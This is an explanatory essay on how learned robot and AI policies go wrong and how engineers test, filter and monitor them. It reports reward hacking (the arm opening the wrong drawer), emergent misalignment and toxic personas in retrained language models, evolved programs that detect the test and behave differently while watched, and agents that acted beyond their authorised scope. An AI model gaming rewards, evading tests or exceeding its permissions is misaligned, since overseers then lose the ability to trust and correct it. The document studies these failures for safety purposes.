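Judging every attempt takes too much time, so some developers use a reward model, a neural network that scores the robot's attempts from camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a physical arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm's policy, trained only for this task and not a VLA, first practised in simulation with scores from Robometer, a published reward model. For comparison, other copies practised with a reward based on the simulator's exact record of which drawer had opened. The team then ran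 each version 120 times on the real arm.

| Reward during practice | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's exact record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, after the team's repair | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Practice with Robometer raised the success rate, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as before. A developer who tracked only successes would have missed this. The difference between Robometer and the exact record was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The team found the same pattern in much larger simulated tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

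Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time. But in most of those failures, the arm achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

Training makes a result more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. In a simplified version of the team's formula, the share of each result after training is proportional to

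share before training × e^(average score ÷ β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The shares before training and the scores of the two drawers come from the simulated experiment. The predictions use a β of 0.5, which fits the overall size of the change.

| Result | Share before | Average score | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
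| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Other failures | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Robometer correctly ranks the middle drawer above the wrong one, but their scores are close and both are far above those of the other failures, so both become more common.

Developers can use the same reasoning to run a check before training. They run the untrained policy a few hundred times, label the results, and compare the average score of wrong-object attempts with the average score of the attempts that those attempts could replace. This check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of Luo and colleagues' simulated studies, and the team made seven of the predictions before training. In a task with three arrangements of coloured cubes, it identified the only arrangement in which Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement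 and disappeared in the other two.

To fix the reward, the team had the simulator return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position after each attempt. Robometer then scored pictures of this corrected scene, in which an attempt on the wrong drawer looked as if nothing had happened. The fix kept the gain in successes, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A simpler rule, which withheld the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

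*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot that practised a simulated assembly task using scores from a vision-language model. The scores rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In contrast, the automatic judge in the FIND experiment stayed close to people's verdicts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, reports that little work has been done on how long a policy can train against such a judge before the judge's scores become unreliable.

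### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal, even though its reward was correct. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is the video game CoinRun. The only way to earn points is to get past enemies and obstacles and reach a coin, which is worth 10 points.

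During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then tested the player in levels where the coin was somewhere else. The player still got past the obstacles skilfully, but ran to the end and missed the coin.

In the training levels, running to the end always led to the coin, so running to the end and going for the coin both earned 10 points, and the reward could not favour either habit. When the coin is off the usual route, running to the end earns nothing. The existing reward already scored this new behaviour correctly, so a better one would not have helped. The car on the ramp, by contrast, keeps earning a high reward for the wrong behaviour.

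Varied training helps. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level. The trained player then went for coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never found one before. This fix is easy, but someone first has to notice that the coin and the end of the level always coincide. Recordings from real kitchens contain too many such coincidences for anyone to vary them all.

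### Doing the usual task whatever the instruction

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mainly by imitation, usually without a reward to misread, but coincidences in their recordings cause similar failures. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still did the task. When they removed the object it was meant to pick up, the robot closed its gripper on empty air.

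In *LangForce* (2026), researchers trained one vision-language-action (VLA) model with instructions and another without. On 24 simulated tasks, the first succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time and the second 44.6 per cent. The models could infer the tasks from the scenes, so a good score on this test is almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose 100 recordings show a mug beside a coffee machine. In 99, the instruction is to put the mug under the machine, and in one it is to put the mug in the sink. A policy that ignores the instruction can still imitate 99 recordings correctly. Using the instruction improves the result only slightly, and ignoring it is simpler, so training tends to produce a policy that ignores it.

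π0.5 makes a different mistake in the tests of *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026). Its arm usually moves to the place where the requested object stood during training, even after someone has moved the object. The researchers examined which parts of the image influenced the network most, and found that these did follow the object to its new place. They then blocked individual connections inside the network, and traced the error to a direct link from the instruction to the movements, which overrode the information from the camera. A test of whether π0.5 could locate objects would therefore have missed the fault.

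Developers can reduce such failures by recording several different tasks in the same scene, so that the picture alone doesn't reveal the task. If this is too expensive, they can change the training instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes "task scrubbing", which disturbs the visual cues that reveal the task, so that the policy has to rely more on the instruction. This addresses only the mistake of ignoring the instruction, so it may not help π0.5, whose arm responds to the instruction but moves to the wrong place.

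### New skills that erase old ones

Training a neural network on a new task changes parameters that its old tasks also depend on, and the new training data contains nothing to preserve the old skills. The resulting loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting in π0.5 on physical robot arms. They trained the model on five tasks in a row, using 500 demonstrations of each, and scored it from 0 to 100 with credit for partial success. After training on all five, it scored 85 on the last task, but only 20 on the first and 0 on the second. Its average was 31.4, while models trained separately for each task averaged 86.9. On five two-arm tasks, the corresponding averages were 38.3 and 88.0.

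The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old demonstrations into each new round of training. With replay, the average score rose to 97.2 on both sets of tasks, higher than the separate models had reached. Keeping 2 per cent of the demonstrations was enough to prevent any loss on average, but developers also have to use them often. When only one training batch in twenty came from the old demonstrations, the robot's scores on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points.

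The results of another study, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), largely agree with these, despite its title. On one set of simulated tasks, the success rate of an older model, π0, on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points without replay, but did not fall when a fifth of the old data was replayed. The VLAs were resistant compared with smaller networks trained from scratch. With 2 per cent of the old data in replay, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points, while the smaller networks lost 40 to 50.

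That study also found that a little retraining restored skills that seemed lost, so the VLAs must have kept part of what they had learned. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated tests make VLAs look better than they are, because the simulated tasks resemble each other and may have been in the original training data.

Whether a robot forgets therefore depends heavily on whether its developers kept the old recordings and used them. RECAP avoids the problem by restarting from the pretrained model each round, which takes more training. A robot that updates itself in a customer's home would also need access to old recordings. Somebody would have to test its old skills after each update, because a robot that has learned to load a dishwasher may show no sign that it can no longer fold a shirt.

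### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Retraining can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the new task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues retrained language models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this broad effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose must have mattered.

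One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from their original training text. Writing unsafe code for an unsuspecting user suits a malicious character, so retraining a model on such code strengthens its internal signals for that character, which then affect its other answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified such signals and found that one, for a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong influence.

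Later experiments tested this explanation by changing the signals directly:

- In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, retraining led to a misalignment rate of 27.7 per cent. When the researchers blocked a small group of these signals during retraining, the rate was zero. When they added the signals to a model that they had not retrained, it rose to as much as 45.4 per cent.
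- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened single signals in models that had behaved well, and produced rates of up to 62 per cent. By adjusting the signals in misaligned models, they brought the rates almost back to normal.

These rates are not comparable because they depend strongly on the questions. But the experiments are good evidence that the signals help cause the behaviour, since adding them produced it and removing them prevented it.

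Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal signals before retraining partly predict its answers afterwards. Vetter and colleagues found that retraining models on web texts about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but retraining them on artificial questions and answers based on the same texts did.

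Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can undo the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that retraining on a small amount of harmless material can reverse it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found that both it and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers, so it looks less certain than the misalignment itself.

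None of these experiments involved a robot. VLAs often start from networks trained on text and images, so a similar effect is conceivable, but it might take a different form in a machine that outputs movements. The experiments do show that testing a retrained model only on its new task can miss important changes.

### Can developers keep only the useful surprises?

Lehman and colleagues describe useful surprises as well as unwanted ones, and both come from the same kind of search. In one experiment, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box. They had disabled the gripper so it could not open, and expected the arm only to push the box. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the fingers apart and lodged firmly between them. This spoiled the experiment, but the same behaviour would be useful in a robot whose gripper had jammed.

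Cully's team had assumed that no gait could keep all six of their robot's feet off the ground, but the search that built its collection of gaits found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, and wondered whether evolution would find Braitenberg's crossed wiring. Many of the robots spun toward the light instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high speeds where Braitenberg's design failed, and it coped better with differences between individual robots.

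If useful and harmful surprises come from the same search, a developer who forbids everything unexpected will lose both. Better objectives and human correction can reduce the harmful ones while keeping the useful ones. Sims's creatures learned to move properly once falling no longer raised their scores, and the repaired drawer reward eliminated most of the wrong-drawer errors without losing the gain in successes. Both fixes changed only the scoring and left the search as free as before.

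But a correction can create a new loophole, as Krcah found. Charles Ofria had a similar problem when he tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new variant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. He eventually succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself during the experiment and removing any that outpaced its ancestors.

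*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines learned simulators, which predict how the world will respond to a robot's actions. It proves that if the set of possible policies is large, an imperfect simulator will almost inevitably rank some pair of them in the wrong order, though training won't necessarily find such a pair. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a robot can plan while avoiding a less strict form of the problem.

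The reply is convincing for failures that people already know about. In most of these cases, though, someone improved the objective only after watching the system do the wrong thing. Luo's check works before training, but only if someone has thought to label the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure. A first surprise does little harm in a closed simulation, where Sims could run his program again, but it can do more outside one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that software agents under test had acted outside their authorised scope. A robot that works near people therefore needs both a better objective and a backup that doesn't depend on it, such as a safety filter that blocks dangerous commands whatever the policy has learned.

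## Can a system that keeps changing be predicted or shown to be safe?

Nobody can predict everything that a learned policy will do, and a test result applies only to the version that was tested. But engineers can often show that a separate, simpler component keeps the robot within a stated limit whatever the policy learns, so this guarantee still holds after the policy is updated. It depends on accurate sensors and a correct model of the robot, and it covers only harms that can be and have been expressed as a limit.

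### What a test record can show

Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher successfully in 18 of 20 trials. That is 90 per cent, but a robot with a true success rate of 75 per cent would do at least as well about one time in eleven. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. A common version, the Wilson interval, contains every rate p for which

|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

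If a system succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 70 to 97 per cent. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval is 85 to 93 per cent. Ten times as many trials make it only about a third as wide.

Rare accidents are harder to rule out. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials. Twenty clean trials are therefore compatible with a robot that fails in about one attempt in seven.

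To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, one robot working day and night would take 15 weeks. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard, because a thousand robots that each do a hundred tasks a day would fail ten times a day between them.

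The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's future work. Thirty thousand trials in one kitchen are weak evidence of how often the robot will fail in other kitchens. Thirty thousand in simulation bound the failure rate only in the simulator, and the real robot's rate may differ because of the reality gap.

### What an update does to old evidence

When developers retrain a policy, they replace the version that produced the test record. How much of the record still counts depends on how much the behaviour has changed:

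failure rate after ≤ failure rate before + share of runs in which the new version behaves differently

Suppose the old version completed 1,000 trials without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at 0.3 per cent. The engineers feed recorded camera images to the new version and find that its commands differ from the old ones in at most 2 per cent of runs. The new failure rate is at most 2.3 per cent. After ordinary retraining, though, nearly every command changes slightly, so the share of runs that differ approaches 100 per cent and the bound becomes useless. Most of the changes may be harmless, but the engineers can't use the old trials to identify the harmful ones.

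An experiment at the Technical University of Munich gives an idea of how large the changes can be. In *CLARE*, Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm five tasks in a row, such as stacking bowls and closing a drawer, and retested it on the earlier tasks after each new one.

| Method | Average success on a task just after learning it | Average later fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
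| Retraining on the new task only | 68% | 80 |
| Retraining on half new and half old data | 60% | 17 |
| CLARE | 62% | None (a gain of 3) |

Each test had only ten runs, so the small gain means little, but a fall of 80 points is far larger than chance would explain. When half the training data was old, the arm closed the drawer in 8 of 10 runs after learning that task, and in 5 of 10 after learning one more. That drop could be luck, but a developer who kept quoting the first figure could not know whether it was.

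CLARE avoids most of the problem by not changing the existing parameters. For each new task it adds small networks called adapters, which increase memory use by about 2 per cent. It also trains small networks to reconstruct the VLA's internal signals for that task. When the robot is running, CLARE switches on the adapter linked to the network with the smallest reconstruction error.

Old test results therefore still apply to an old task, as long as the robot switches on the same adapters as before. Engineers can check that on recordings, without running the arm. They can also reuse the test scenes, because starting both versions from identical positions removes one source of chance from the comparison. If a separate component enforces a limit, all the evidence for that limit still applies.

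### Limits during learning

An ordinary reward lets successes offset harm. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for a delivery and loses 3 for a collision. A reckless policy with ten deliveries and one collision an hour scores 7, and a careful one with six deliveries and no collisions scores 6, so training favours the reckless one. If the robot lost 5 points for a collision, training would favour the careful policy, but the developer has to guess the penalty in advance.

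In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer states the limit instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

For example, the limit d could be 0.1 collisions an hour. In a common method, the program maximises reward − λ × collision rate and finds a suitable λ itself, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is well below.

However, the constraint applies to an average, so a robot that collides once every ten hours satisfies it even if it hits a child. The policy will also usually break the limit many times during training, which is fine in a simulator but not in a home.

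Safe exploration tries to respect the limit during learning as well. In 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used such a method to tune the controller of a real drone. Like the six-legged robot's search for a new gait, the method used a Gaussian process to predict how untested settings would perform. But that search added a bonus for uncertainty, while a safe search subtracts it and permits a trial only if

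prediction − 2 × uncertainty ≥ the lowest safe performance

Suppose the lowest safe performance is 0.5, and the program checks each setting by subtracting twice the uncertainty from the predicted performance. A setting with a prediction of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.1 passes, because the result is 0.55. Another has a higher prediction, 0.9, but fails because its uncertainty of 0.25 brings the result down to 0.4. If trials of nearby settings go well, the second setting's uncertainty falls and the program may permit it later.

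The search needs a safe setting to start from, and it assumes that similar settings perform similarly. That assumption is reasonable for a few numbers in a drone's controller, but not for the billions of parameters in a VLA, where a small change may alter a grasp completely.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller, whose learning is unrestricted, with a second controller simple enough to verify. A monitor selects which of the two drives the machine, and it has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

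For a wheeled robot, the simple controller can be a program that brakes. Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 m/s, it brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. From top speed, the robot needs

v²/(2 × braking) = 4/4 = 1 m

to stop, and it can cover another 0.2 m before the next check. The monitor must therefore hand over when a fixed obstacle is within 1.2 m. Engineers have to verify the brakes, the distance sensor and this one rule. The policy can change every night without affecting the argument.

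Simplex depends on a simple controller that keeps the robot safe, and finding one is difficult. A wheeled robot can stop, but a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame lets the food burn. Simplex also replaces the learned behaviour entirely when it switches to the simple controller. If the monitor is too cautious, the simple controller will control the robot much of the time.

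### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the current form of the method in the 2010s. It requires, at every moment,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may fall, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. If the robot always uses the full allowance, h shrinks as e^(−αt), which approaches zero and never gets there.

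If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, then h is the distance between them minus 0.5 m, and α could be 1 per second.

| Distance | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | None |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | The robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

A safety filter built on this condition looks for the permitted command closest to what the policy asked for:

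minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the policy commands 0.8 m/s toward a person 0.7 m away and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed toward the person to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. When the person is far away, the filter changes nothing.

Georgia Tech's Robotarium lets outsiders run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. The laboratory can't predict what people will upload, so it uses barrier functions to filter the commands sent to the wheels and keep the robots from colliding. The owner of a policy that rewrites itself has much the same problem, because they can't predict what it will do either.

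The guarantee holds only if the measurements are accurate. If a camera overestimates distances by 0.3 m, a robot 0.7 m from a person will approach at 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, and will stop 0.2 m away. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from h, but they have to know what it is. If the camera misses the person altogether, the filter can't calculate h for that person.

The model of the robot matters too. Following the limit exactly requires braking at α²h. With α at 1 per second, the robot must brake at 1 m/s² from a distance of 1.5 m. With α at 3 per second, it could approach at 3 m/s but would then have to brake at 9 m/s², which would tip over many robots or make their wheels slip.

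People also move. If someone 0.7 m away walks toward the robot at 0.6 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.4 m/s to keep the closing speed at 0.2 m/s. If a wall is behind the robot, no command satisfies the condition. A usable barrier has to account for such situations early enough for the robot to avoid them, and finding one is much harder for a whole humanoid in a crowded room than for a disc on an empty floor.

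### Harms that no distance captures

A filter that checks positions, speeds and forces won't stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The robot can keep its distance from everyone and move normally, so the filter will pass every command. The harm comes from the stove melting the plastic, which the filter doesn't check for.

Schoellig's group, which also produced CLARE, has tested a partial remedy in a real kitchen. Brunke and colleagues had a language model list unsafe combinations, such as a cup of water above a laptop, and a program turned these into barrier functions so that the filter could keep the cup out of the space above the laptop. The mathematics guarantees only that the robot avoids the combinations on the list, so the filter does not protect against any that the language model leaves out.

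Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) tests this kind of judgement with questions about whether actions would be undesirable in situations taken from sources such as robots' camera images and hospital injury reports. With the best set of written rules, which a model had generated, the models' answers agreed with people's judgements 84.3 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better.

However, the arm can still pick up the wrong bowl when the verdict about a bowl is correct. A system that judges only the instruction would have approved the MESA trials in which π0.5 handled the wrong object.

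### Noticing that a policy is about to fail

When nobody can specify the limit, a developer can try to detect when the policy is in a situation it can't handle. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect this from a VLA's internal signals, using recordings of successes and failures. Because collecting failures on a physical robot is expensive and can be dangerous, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that needs no recorded failures, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*.

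They train two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and measure how much the copies disagree. At each step in refining random numbers into a movement, both copies propose a change, v₁ and v₂, to the same half-finished movement, and the program calculates

score = average of [s/(1 − s)] × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s is how far the refinement has progressed, from 0 to 1. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at nine-tenths, so disagreement over a nearly finished movement counts most. The team proved that, under certain assumptions, the continuous version of this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two copies' possible movements.

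Comparing the two copies distinguishes a policy that has not learned what to do from one that has several workable options. If a shirt can be lifted by the collar or the sleeve, both copies may choose either at random, but with the same odds, so the score stays low. They tend to diverge on an unfamiliar object because they have learned no common way to handle it. Detectors that only look for unusual camera images do worse, because a policy can often cope with an unusual scene. Two such detectors raised no false alarm in 58 and 54 per cent of successful attempts, compared with 81 per cent for the new one.

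The team sets the alarm threshold from a few successful runs of each task (ten on the physical arm), using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms. For example, if the threshold is the highest score among ten successes, an eleventh success under the same conditions has at most a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. The method gives no similar guarantee that the alarm will catch a failure, and its limit on false alarms is less reliable when conditions change.

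For the physical tests, the team placed unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background of three tasks. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Version of the detector | Balanced accuracy on the physical arm | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms |
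| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two copies, least computation | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a randomly altered copy of it | 68% | 29 ms |

Across simulated and physical tests, two copies averaged 72 per cent, eight points above the best rival. If the detector's figure of 81 per cent for successes it did not flag comes from the same tests, it caught about 63 per cent of failures. For a robot that would fail in 10 of 100 attempts, the detector would flag about 6 of the failures and 17 of the successes, so most alarms would be false and about 4 failures would be missed. That is useful for deciding when to call a person over, but far too weak to be the only protection against injury.

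Landeg and Tambe's failure predictor caught more failures with fewer false alarms, but it needed thousands of labelled attempts and worked only in simulation, so the two results do not show which kind of detector is better.

Checking for disagreement can also miss errors, because two copies trained on the same recordings can learn the same bad habit. Two copies of π0.5, for instance, would probably both reach for where an object was during training.

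### The robot from Munich that stops

Technische Universität München presented this work to the public in November 2026 in *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations*, which describes a robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure. Researchers then demonstrate the movement, retrain the system on it, and store the new skill in an adapter so that the robot keeps its existing skills. The description matches the two methods that Römer, Schoellig and their colleagues had tested separately.

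The detector can also help choose what to demonstrate. The program favours tasks on which the copies disagree most, and within each task it picks the most uncertain starting position. After 150 demonstrations on the physical arm, the average success rate, including partial credit for unfinished tasks, was 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best rival selection method. The rival methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to reach the same level, if they reached it at all. Technische Universität München says the approach reduces training by up to 20 per cent.

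The term "self-reflective" overstates what the system does, since it consists of two networks and a subtraction. The university's claim that the robot can keep learning without putting people at risk also goes further than the experiments support. Römer and colleagues measured whether alarms coincided with failed tasks, but not whether stopping prevented injuries, and a 47 per cent success rate shows that the work is at an early stage. They also warn that some scenes look simple but turn out to be difficult, for example because of how objects behave on contact. Uncertainty measured from the first image would not reveal this difficulty.

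A robot can avoid failing on its own by asking for help at every step, but then it is useless. Its failure rate therefore means little without the number of requests. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports both for a VLA that looks up similar demonstrations as it works. A network trained to estimate uncertainty balanced success and requests better than two simpler signals: how far the scene differed from the stored demonstrations and how widely the VLA's possible actions varied.

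### One demonstration, many arms

Researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) took almost the opposite approach. They worked out in advance what each arm can physically do and built that into the controller, a method they call "kinematic intelligence". Gupta, Salunkhe and Billard published it in *Science Robotics* in 2026.

The problem appears when one arm copies a movement from a person or another arm. Suppose an arm with two links, each 0.5 m long, draws its hand straight back toward the shoulder at 0.1 m/s. The elbow has to turn at about 16° a second when it is bent by 90°, and at about 131° a second when it is bent by only 10°. If the arm is perfectly straight, no joint speed is high enough. Engineers call such a posture a singularity, and a movement that is easy for one arm may take another through one.

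Gupta and colleagues classified arms with three rotating joints, which are building blocks of many commercial robots, focusing on noncuspidal arms. An arm can often put its hand in the same place with different postures, such as elbow up and elbow down. A noncuspidal arm can't switch between them without passing through a singularity, so a controller that avoids singularities also keeps the arm in one family of postures. A cuspidal arm can switch without passing through a singularity, so the change can go unnoticed, and the hand may return to its starting point with the joints in different positions.

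The demonstrated skill becomes what New Atlas' *Dissimilar robots can 'learn' to perform tasks without needing new code* calls a "globally stable dynamical system". This is a rule that assigns a direction and speed to every position, so that all paths lead to the goal. The simplest such rule is

velocity = −k × (position − goal)

With k at 1 per second, the distance to the goal halves about every 0.7 seconds, wherever the arm starts and however often someone pushes it aside. An engineer can prove this without running any trials, which nobody can do for a typical VLA.

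In a test on an assembly line, several different robots each did part of a task. Gupta told New Atlas that the robots still completed the task when the team changed which robot did each step, and that each robot stayed within "safe and feasible limits". In EPFL's own account, *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (Luterbacher, 2026), the stated aim is that a user brings the idea and "the robot should take care of the rest".

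Here, "safe" means only that the method keeps an arm within its joint limits and away from postures it can't control. That makes the movement predictable, but a predictable movement can still be harmful, for example if the arm throws a stone instead of a ball.

The experts quoted in NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans*, an NPR story, worried mostly about issues that the analysis of joints does not cover. Susan Schneider, who studies AI at Florida Atlantic University, said that people could turn later versions into weapons. She also rejected the idea that impressive learning is evidence enough of consciousness. Robert Platt, a roboticist at Northeastern University, called the work a breakthrough but would not predict when such robots might reach homes, because language models had improved so suddenly. Gupta himself wanted rules "really soon" on who operates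 a robot and how.

### Tested batches or continuous learning

Developers can release a frozen policy, collect recordings from robots in use, retrain, test the result and release it as the next version. Or they can let each robot update its own parameters as it works, as the FIND system did with its small correcting network. The first method is easier to test statistically, because showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 25 hours at five minutes each. Monthly releases leave time for this, but a policy that updates every few minutes would change many times before the test ended.

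Frequent updates also increase the chance of approving a dangerous version by mistake. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of versions that are slightly too dangerous. If a developer submits 20 such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Continuous learning has advantages, though. A robot whose software is fixed between updates will keep dropping the same mug until the next update. Its test results also become less reliable even without an update, because its joints wear and people buy new appliances. A faulty update reaches every customer at once, whereas a bad habit that one robot learns on its own stays in one house. But a thousand robots learning separately soon become a thousand different versions, and testing one is little help in predicting how the others will behave.

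Some designs adapt quickly but keep the part that changes small. Rapid motor adaptation changes only eight numbers while its parameters stay frozen, so engineers could test the robot across the range of those numbers and block values outside it. FIND limits the size of its corrections to the VLA's commands. Such limits make continuous learning defensible for an arm sorting cubes on a table, where a mistake does little harm. For a robot that lifts people or handles boiling water, updating in tested batches behind a fixed safety filter has much better support.

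Even updating in batches involves a choice about who carries the risk. If the company with a thousand robots, each doing a hundred tasks a day, gives a new version to ten of them first, it needs a month to collect 30,000 attempts. Updating all of them would cut that to about seven hours but include every customer in the test.

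## Who is responsible when a machine changes after it is sold?

When a robot learns something harmful after its sale, somebody can owe compensation or have a duty to prevent the harm, even if nobody deserves blame. EU law places most of these duties on the manufacturer. From December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for what its product learns in use, and from January 2027 it must keep a learning machine within limits set in advance. It is much less clear who must check the changed behaviour.

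An invented case helps compare the arguments and the laws. A wheeled warehouse robot carries boxes from shelves to packing tables. It times its trips and updates the parameters of its route planner. Six weeks after delivery, it starts to use a narrow passage behind the tables, which saves nine seconds a trip. When a packer steps back from her table, the robot hits her and breaks her ankle. The manufacturer never tested that passage, and the warehouse company did not know that the robot was using it.

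### The argument that nobody is to blame

The best-known argument about such cases dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
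3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. It learns by trial and error, which makes some mistakes unavoidable even if the engineers did everything right.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be justly responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do some of the tasks it needs done.

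Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. In one of his examples, a future AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power and then injures a small child. The argument applies equally to the warehouse robot, since nobody chose the passage behind the tables.

### The decision to sell it

The usual reply is that the manufacturer controlled whether to sell a robot that picks its own routes among people. It could have fixed the routes, closed some areas to the robot or required a person to approve each new route. Even without knowing which passage the robot would find, the manufacturer could have known that a robot rewarded for speed would sooner or later take a short cut close to somebody.

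If a hundred of these robots each make 200 trips a day, and one trip in a million injures a person, the manufacturer can expect an injury about every 50 days, but can't know where. Matthias says that such statistics don't help settle who is responsible because they don't guarantee against errors. That seems to dismiss them too quickly. If a car company knew that the brakes would fail in one car in ten thousand, most people would hold it responsible for any resulting crash, even though it couldn't have said which car would fail.

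Matthias partly anticipates the reply. In a footnote about elevators that learn, he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative. The warehouse does have a safe alternative, because fixed routes would add only nine seconds to each trip. His fifth premise is stronger for another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist.

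The reply closes only part of the gap. Even if the manufacturer had tested hundreds of learned routes and warned the buyer, and the buyer had trained its staff, the robot might still have hit the packer. In that case, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. But the same is true of many ordinary accidents, and Matthias accepts those. He says that if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines create a new problem only if such accidents become common, or if companies can use "it learned that by itself" to excuse carelessness.

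### Compensation, explanation and prevention

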